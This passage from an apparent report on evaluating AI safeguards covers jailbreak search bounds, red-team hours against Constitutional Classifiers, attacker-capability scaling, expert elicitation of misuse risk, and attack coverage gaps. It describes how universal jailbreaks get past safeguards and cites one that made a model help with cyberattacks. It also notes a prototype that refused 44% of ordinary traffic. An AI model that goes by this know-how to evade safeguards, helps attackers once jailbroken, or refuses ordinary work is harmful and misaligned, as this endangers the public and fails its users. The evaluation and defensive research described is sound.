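If 1,000 combinations all fail, *p*, the share that are universal jailbreaks, is at most about 0.3%. If it were higher, the search would have found at least one more than 95% of the time. An attacker drawing combinations at random would then need to try at least 333 on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost more than $14,200.

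This bound applies only to random search through these building blocks. It concerns the share of combinations that work, and 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000 working jailbreaks. It is also a bound on the average effort, so a lucky attacker could succeed with much less.

The dollar figure looks doubtful. FAR.AI gives the same bound of $14,200 for the attacker who screens combinations and the one who doesn't. By its own formula, an attacker who discards nearly every combination after 8 attempts should pay about 8/103 as much as one who always makes 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the bound for the one who does should be nearer $1,100. The bound is also the same for every model, although their prices per query presumably differ. The safest reading of ">$14,200" is that the search found nothing.

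The zeros do not mean that no universal jailbreak exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### What the expert added

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert had found new weaknesses or only exploited known ones better. They compared the average success rates of the two sets of combinations across ten cases, five domains for each of the two weaker models. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both sets ranked the cases in the same order. They conclude that expert choice improved attacks on the weak points that random search had already exposed but did not uncover new ones.

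The high correlation is good evidence that random search can locate a model's weakest domains. It is weak evidence that experts would find nothing new, because the comparison used only one red-teamer, who had to use the same 67 building blocks and spread the choices evenly over the 23 framings. Those limits left little room to discover another kind of weakness. A random search that takes little effort can probably show developers where protection is thin while badly understating how easily an expert would get through.

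### Expert hours

Counting the hours an attack takes captures some of the ingenuity that dollar estimates leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The government institute's expert red-teamers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

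The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours went into developing a new attack. Since anyone can copy a published jailbreak, releasing the new attack could cut the next attacker's time from hours to minutes without any change to the model.

The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the time needed to find them varied widely, even among recent models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the newest models, some companies' took 30 minutes to break and others' took 5 hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

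Attackers' tools also change, so the time an attack took before a team had a particular tool may be a poor guide to how long the same attack would take with it. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

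### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of hours spent attacking a single kind of defence. That defence, Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate models to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic trains these models on examples generated from a written list of allowed and disallowed content.

For the first test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find one jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody succeeded. Nine of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got more than six answers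 at that standard, but none described one that got more than five answers in full detail.

The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and corrected them with participants' own reports. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that relying on self-reports may have made the estimate too high. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product and probably stopped some jailbreaks too.

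Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people passed at least one question and estimates that together they spent 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested a new version that reads each answer together with the question and monitors signals inside the chatbot. This version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In about 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, but no universal jailbreak.

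| | First bounty | Public challenge | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Feedback | After submission, usually with one retry | Immediate, from an automated grader | Practice questions with marking guides |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### What "none in 3,000 hours" supports

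The rule of three applies to hours as well as to combinations, if each hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak. No success in 4,720 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, that attackers like these find a universal jailbreak less than once every 1,570 hours or so. At the low end of the interval, 3,242 hours, the bound would be once every 1,080 hours. For the successor's 1,736 hours, it is weaker still, at once every 580 hours, even though the successor's defence may well be stronger.

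But attackers' hours aren't interchangeable, because their skill varies so much. Suppose that an expert would find a universal jailbreak after 100 hours on average, that other participants would never find one, and that experts contribute 1% of a test's 3,000 hours. The test then includes only 30 expert hours and has a 74% chance of producing no universal jailbreak. Five such experts working together would find one after an average of 20 hours each, but a reader who learns that 3,000 hours of testing produced none might conclude that the defence can withstand thousands of hours of attack.

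A person who keeps attacking the same system also learns about it, so their later hours build on their earlier ones. In the first bounty, 183 people spent a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each. Cunningham and colleagues report that one universal jailbreak against an intermediate version of their system took 100 hours to find. A test in which most people stop after a day or two could easily miss an attack like that.

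In the same study, bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to another intermediate version of the defence without finding a universal jailbreak. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some in that version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The same result can also look very different depending on whether evaluators report time per success or total time. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against a version of the older classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours each. That average excludes the time spent by people who failed. If 100 people each spend about 30 hours and one succeeds after 27, an evaluator could report either "broken in 27 hours" or "one jailbreak in 3,000 hours". The institute's 7 hours is time per success and Sharma and colleagues' 4,720 hours is total time, so comparing them reveals little about which system was stronger.

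Pay affects who takes part and how long they stay. The first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of estimated work, and most of the money presumably went to a small number of people. A skilled security tester can earn more than that elsewhere without the risk of getting nothing. Participants also had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail of an unprotected model's. Anthropic later raised the top prize and added a bonus for more detailed answers.

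The measured effort depends just as much on what counts as success. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak working on only some of the ten questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter target because someone without training would need reliable help with most steps of making a weapon. Their target suits that threat, but a partial jailbreak may be enough for someone who already knows nine steps and needs the tenth. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest, but only four contained answers to the hardest.

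But some rules help attackers. The public challenge's automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem of uneven effort by counting serious weaknesses per thousand queries. A serious weakness is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design, or 0.019 per thousand, and one in 198,000 queries to the final system, or 0.005 per thousand. The final system's rate is nearly four times lower, but the counts are very small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses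 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The intermediate version that the outside experts broke had five in 569,000 queries, and at that rate the chance of one or none in 198,000 would be 48%. The test therefore gives some evidence that the final system is better than the older design, and almost none that it is better than the intermediate version.

A result of "none in 3,000 hours" is strong evidence that a model lacks weaknesses that many moderately skilled people would find quickly. To support a claim about experts, an evaluator needs to know how many of the hours came from experts and how long each expert worked on the problem.

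### Predicting success from the capability gap

Human skill is hard to measure and impossible to hold constant. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) replaced human attackers with language models whose general ability they could measure. They first retrained the attacking models not to refuse the task, then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. Each attacker used automated methods that imitate human jailbreakers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench goals.

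One study measured models' capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers' success correlated most closely with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, perhaps because jailbreaking relies on persuasion. But strong models do well in nearly every subject, so this correlation does not establish what makes a good attacker.

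To predict success, Panfilov and colleagues convert each percentage *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), called its logit. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score can reflect a large change in ability. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and for a typical target they found:

logit of success rate = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

They then used the formula to forecast how well people would do against future models, assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. It implies these success rates:

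| Target's exam score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, human red-teamers will gradually become useless for testing robustness, and a failed human attack on a very capable model will be weak evidence that better attackers would fail too.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's ability to jailbreak a model, and people carry what they learn from one goal to the next, unlike the automated attackers. In "The Attacker Moves Second", people as a group beat the automated search. Panfilov and colleagues also left four early Llama models out of the forecast. These models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

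The UK AI Security Institute, however, used attacks from a public competition and found that a model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation better, because static attacks chosen by one person broke two flagship models and failed completely against two others. A company's investment in safeguards is probably a better guide to how hard its model is to jailbreak than the model's exam scores.

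The other half of the prediction, that better attackers will succeed more often against an unchanged target, is easier to believe. By the formula, an attacker scoring 62% on the exam would succeed 9% of the time against a target scoring 80%, and an attacker scoring 89.8% would succeed 64% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. An estimate of the effort and skill an attack takes should include its date and the tools the attackers had.

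## Asking experts what attackers can do

A red team can measure how long it takes to jailbreak a model, but not how many criminals will keep trying for that long or how much harm they will do with the model's help. Evaluators usually have to ask experts about both, and experts who are asked casually tend to answer without much care. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from a group of experts. It is well established in industries where disasters are too rare for past records to show how likely they are. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, for example, drew on several hundred experts (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

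### Splitting the attack into steps

Hardly anyone can estimate directly how much damage criminals will do with a given model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore split the question into four:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

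They then divided an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and copying data. In their model, an attack succeeds only if every step does. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, given that the attacker has completed the previous one. This condition matters because attackers who have already broken in are probably more skilled than average, or have picked a poorly defended victim.

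Experts can judge single steps more easily than whole attacks, but multiplying their estimates for each step magnifies small disagreements. If one expert gives each of five steps a 60% chance of success and another gives each 70%, their estimates for the whole attack are 8% and 17%.

### The Delphi and IDEA protocols

The evaluator next needs experts on different parts of the problem, such as investigators who have seen how criminals work and researchers who know what AI models can do. In practice, a panel consists largely of whoever agrees to take part. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

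The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is the best-known procedure for questioning a panel of experts. The experts first answer separately and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. These rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate the group. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months.

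The IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", is a variant with two rounds of estimates and an open discussion between them. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. The organisers then combine the final estimates mathematically.

For each question, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies in that range. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30% and 60% confidence in that range. Another expert may have given a range with 90% confidence, so the organisers need to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. A simple way is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which widens the first expert's range to between 5% and 35%.

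### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a criminal group will get its malware past a company's defences. After two rounds, their estimates are 2%, 10% and 60%. Four common ways of pooling them give very different results:

| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 13% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24% |
| Cooke's weights, as calculated below | 51% |

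The median doesn't depend on how far the highest estimate is from the others. If the third expert had said 90% instead of 60%, the median would still be 10%, while the arithmetic mean would rise to 34%. The second rule converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three together and takes the cube root. With the original 60% estimate, this gives odds of 0.15, or a probability of 13%. An expert who considers success very unlikely has more influence on this result than on the arithmetic mean.

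The risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer questions to which the organisers already know the answers. For each of these calibration questions, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 45% chance of falling in each half of the range, and a 5% chance of falling above the high value. The method measures how far an expert's results stray from this pattern:

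*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four parts, and *p* is the share that should have fallen there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a *D* at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a score for how narrow the ranges are, so experts can't raise their weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

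The three experts in the example answer ten calibration questions. Assume that their ranges are equally informative and that the cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Estimate | True answers below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 16% |
| B | 10% | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 0% |
| C | 60% | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 84% |

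Expert A's *D* is 20 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 0.667), or 6.2. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 10% of the time, so the score is 0.10. The pooled estimate is 0.16 × 2% + 0.84 × 60%, or about 51%.

With so few calibration questions, a small change in the results can change the weights a lot. If two more true answers had fallen within expert A's ranges, leaving one below and one above, A's score would be 0.83 and the pooled estimate would drop from 51% to 25%. Weighting doesn't always matter this much. In a study of future sea levels that used Cooke's method, Lorenz and Fritz found that the weighted median for 2050 was close to the median with equal weights.

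For attacks that use AI, the bigger problem is finding suitable calibration questions. An expert who can answer questions about last year's ransomware payments from memory may be no better than others at judging what criminals will do with a new model.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour online workshop to try out the method described earlier for turning benchmark scores into risk estimates. They used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions that records the fastest human team's solving time for each. They chose five malware-related puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

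For each puzzle, the experts imagined a language model that could solve it but nothing harder. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a 25% chance without a language model. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise it.

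The organisers invited twenty people and eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The organisers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. That left seven usable final estimates for each of the two easiest puzzles and five for each of the others. The published individual answers give these averages:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
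|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The groups almost agreed about the weakest model but were 34 percentage points apart on the strongest. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, unlike the messy work of developing real malware, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Observing people as they try realistic tasks with and without a model might settle this disagreement, but adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not.

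The result also depends on how the estimates are pooled. For the strongest model, the five final estimates were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. Their mean is 58% and their median is 70%, while giving the two groups equal weight produces 55%. If one more member of group B had stayed and estimated 38%, the median would have fallen from 70% to 54%.

Discussion can correct mistakes. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%, probably after the discussion revealed a misunderstanding. But discussion also makes the answers less independent. The two remaining members of group B gave identical final answers on each of the last three puzzles, and one of them wrote that the discussion had changed how they judged the hardest. The five estimates may therefore represent little more than two separate opinions. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle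 because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the approach on a much larger scale, to nine scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Their nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks by an organised criminal group on small companies. That scenario had ten factors with five capability levels each, so a full set of estimates consisted of 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. The experts had to revisit these in a second round.

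The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and Murray and colleagues suspect this expert ignored the baseline. They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were about as confident in their unusual estimates as in their ordinary ones.

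The models suggest that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

Both studies assume that the attacker has full access to the model's abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by running a copy without them. Their estimates therefore can't show how much a model's robustness reduces the risk. An evaluator who wants to know that needs a further estimate, the chance *a* that an attacker gets such access. If access makes no difference until it is complete, the workshop's average for the strongest model gives:

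chance of success = 25% + *a* × (58% − 25%)

If half of all criminal groups get access, the average chance of success is about 42%. Attack tests can help estimate *a*, but so can knowing which other models criminals could use instead.

### Language models as simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray, Quarks and colleagues replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than the volunteers could have provided. The model played five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

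The researchers could compare the two kinds of panel only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These errors compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If a panel puts the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success each at half the true value, its total will be an eighth of the right one. The human experts' figures sometimes implied an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figures did.

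Nobody knows whether the human experts were right. But if human panels would have given similarly higher figures in the other eight scenarios, the published results there are much lower than a human study would have produced. A reviewer checking for implausible values could easily miss this, because each estimate can look plausible even when all of them are low. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which makes no sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

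Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They had the panels predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predictions and results was between 0.91 and 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within tasks was weak on one benchmark and negative on the other two. The panels thus relied heavily on knowledge of particular AI models, and no comparable knowledge exists about particular criminal groups.

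They also repeated the malware workshop. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This is limited support for replacing human experts with a simulated panel. A panel that agrees closely with group A must disagree with group B, so agreement with human experts can't validate it on a question that divides them.

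Giving one model five personalities also adds little diversity. In a replication of the ransomware study, answers from different personalities on the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while answers from the same personality on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel saw a summary of everyone's answers, the gap between personalities shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five simulated experts on one model is therefore closer to one opinion than to five. The choice of model can even change the direction of the error. Sonnet 4.5 had given lower quantities than the human experts, but Opus 4.1 gave higher ones in the scenarios with more capable AI.

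The great advantage of a simulated panel is that an evaluator can quickly question it again. The ransomware study's briefing put the share of victims who pay at 30% and their payment at $550,000. When asked about the size of the payment, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the panels' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Doing this with human experts could have taken weeks.

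Language models are also getting better at general forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) on ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with people. This is good evidence that models can forecast questions whose answers eventually become known. For estimates of how many attackers there are and how persistent they will be, a simulated panel is more useful for finding unclear questions before human experts see them.

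### Forecasts of what models will be able to do

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to check than most estimates of risk because benchmark results are public. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. The first results came in on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
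| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress exceeded the forecasts on three benchmarks but fell short on the only one that measured robustness. The 66.6% score matches that of the leading 2021 model described earlier, so the record had apparently not improved in a year. These results show that forecasters can be too pessimistic about capability and too optimistic about robustness, but one robustness benchmark over one year can't establish that robustness generally improves more slowly than capability.

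The forecasters were also overconfident. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their 90% ranges, though this was partly luck, since the 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that a year later, one of two results again fell far outside the forecast range.

Other surveys have found the same overconfidence. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about how well an AI system would do in a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

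More recent forecasts have also underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main exception, but were only slightly too optimistic.

Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was more than most people expected, but models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

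An evaluator who asks experts when models will gain a dangerous ability should therefore expect the predicted date to be too late, and should repeat the question often. Estimates that depend on a benchmark score stay useful for longer, because the evaluator can look up the new score. Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 within 2025, so the workshop's estimates for models that solve the hardest puzzles probably apply now.

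### Estimates of what people will do with them

Experts can underestimate AI models' capabilities without underestimating their harm. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The best test of a forecast about misuse comes from biology, where forecasters expected AI to help people much more than it did.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks:

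| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to 5 of 76 people without language models and 4 of 77 with them, so the difference between the groups means little. But the overall median forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the group with language models, and even the superforecasters expected about 12.

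The superforecasters did best here, though they did worst at predicting AI capability in Todd's review, and the virologists did worst despite knowing the laboratory work. One experiment with small panels is too little evidence to conclude that experts in a subject are generally bad at estimating misuse. But evaluators can't assume that a panel of one kind of expert will suit every question. Novices in an experiment also differ from real attackers, who choose their own goals and may work for years.

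Most estimates of how attackers will behave are even harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

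Suppose the world then goes ten years without such an epidemic. The chance of this is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore barely help us decide between two estimates that differ by a factor of five.

Most participants in the same study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk would be about 1.5% once this happened. Yet Parry and colleagues ran their survey later that year and got a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. They surveyed different people, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Still, experts' estimates of what the risk would be if AI gained a capability may be a poor guide to what experts estimate once it has.

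The 2025 study also covered safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with measures against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the increase. But the 0.4% estimate doesn't separate out the effect of preventing jailbreaks, and the experts did not test whether any company's safeguards work.

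Cyberattacks are far more common than epidemics, which should make forecasts about them easier to score. But investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, or whether the attack would have failed without it.

### The charge of false precision

Critics can reasonably object that this process presents guesses as measurements. A figure of 58% looks precise, and a reader may never learn that it averages the estimates of two groups, one at about 72% and the other at about 38%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that numerical risk assessment works well for nuclear plants partly because engineers can list the ways a plant might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system.

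The main reply is that a decision made without numbers relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Suppose a company can spend $2 million on a filter that halves the chance of an attack costing $100 million. On cost alone, the filter is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 4%. A manager who rejects it because nobody can know the chance has still acted as if it were below 4%, and colleagues who think it is 20% may never discover that they disagree with the manager.

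Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" can hardly be proved wrong, unlike a prediction that it will rise tenfold. Parry and colleagues could show that the virologists were wrong only because the virologists had given figures.

This reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. A poor estimate can do more harm as a number than as a vague worry, since people may copy the number into a report without the range or the reasons. Organisers can reduce that risk by publishing every expert's estimate and reasoning, and by checking whether a different pooling rule would change the decision. Suppose a company had decided to delay a release whenever the chance of successful malware exceeded 50%. It would have waited under all three ways of pooling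 the workshop's answers, but gone ahead if it had used only Group B's. The company would then know that its decision depended on how much a skilled model helps unskilled criminals, and could pay for an experiment to find out.

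## Estimating what the chosen attacks missed

Coverage is the share of possible attacks that an evaluation represents. Nobody can list every possible attack, so evaluators can't calculate this share by counting. They can still estimate some of what they missed, but the right method depends on which of three gaps they want to fill.

The narrowest gap in testing consists of untried variants of an attack the evaluator used, such as the same jailbreak in different words or the same search with different settings. A wider gap consists of known types of attack the evaluator left out, perhaps for lack of time, and the widest of types nobody has thought of. For example, someone who tested an image classifier in 2010 could not have included the subtle changes to colour values that researchers discovered a few years later.

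| Gap | Methods that can reach it |
|---|---|
| Untried variants of a known attack | Trying more settings, statistical estimates, audits with planted examples, mathematical proof |
| Known types left out | Listing the exclusions, running at least one attack of each type, hiding some types from the defender |
| Types nobody has thought of | Reasoning from what a defence assumes, watching for new attacks after release |

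### Variants of a known attack

Changing an attack's settings can matter as much as changing the attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies AI agents that learn by trial and error to control simulated walking robots. The attacker is a trained model that slightly alters what the robot senses. If the attacker's training settings are poorly suited to the target, it learns little and the robot looks robust.

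The researchers ran 432 versions of one attack, each with different settings, against six defences. For each defence, they picked the strongest 5%, about 22 versions. The six lists had little in common, so an evaluator who reused the settings that had broken one defence could easily have missed the settings that broke another.

If 22 of the 432 versions break a new defence and an evaluator tries 30 at random, there is about a one in five chance that none of the 30 will work. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 trained attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, drawn from three types of attack, and the evaluation took about 8,300 processor-hours for each kind of robot.

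Averages can hide the few versions that work. One agent had the best mean and median scores across the 432 versions but failed catastrophically against some of them. Another had no catastrophic failures but ranked lower on both averages. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an agent's worst result, or its average result against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

Even thousands of versions of one attack would not have shown how vulnerable one defended robot was. It normally scored 5,781 points. The strongest attackers of one type reduced its score only to 4,701, a loss of about a fifth, but the strongest of another type reduced it to 1,624.

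### Known types left out

An evaluator can address part of this gap by listing what the tests missed. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product for language models, reports that it did not cover attacks hidden in images or attacks aimed at newer models, and it describes its coverage of less common languages as a known gap. With such a list, a buyer whose customers write in Swahili knows to ask for another test, though the list doesn't make the product more robust.

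A coverage score can look more reassuring than a list of exclusions but give less information. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six preset threat categories its attacks triggered. Triggering all six would mean that the attacks found at least one weakness in each category, but they could still have missed most of the weaknesses in a category. The score also excludes any threat outside the six categories.

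Leaving out one type of attack can reverse a comparison between safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards with two jailbreak searches: a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, and a search driven by a language model. Each search made 300 attempts per safeguard, three for each of 100 harmful behaviours. The table shows how many attempts succeeded against two of the safeguards, with the guard's counts calculated from the published rates.

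| Safeguard | Genetic search | Search driven by a language model | Broken by both | By genetic search only | By the other only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 20 | 205 | 2 |
| Guard | 3% | 19% | 3 | 6 | 55 |

An evaluator who ran only the genetic search would have concluded that the guard stopped nearly everything. The other search got past the guard about six times as often, even though it typically tried only 24 candidates per behaviour to the genetic search's 720. The unequal budgets make the first row hard to interpret, but they can't explain the second, where the search with the smaller budget did better.

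### Holding attacks back

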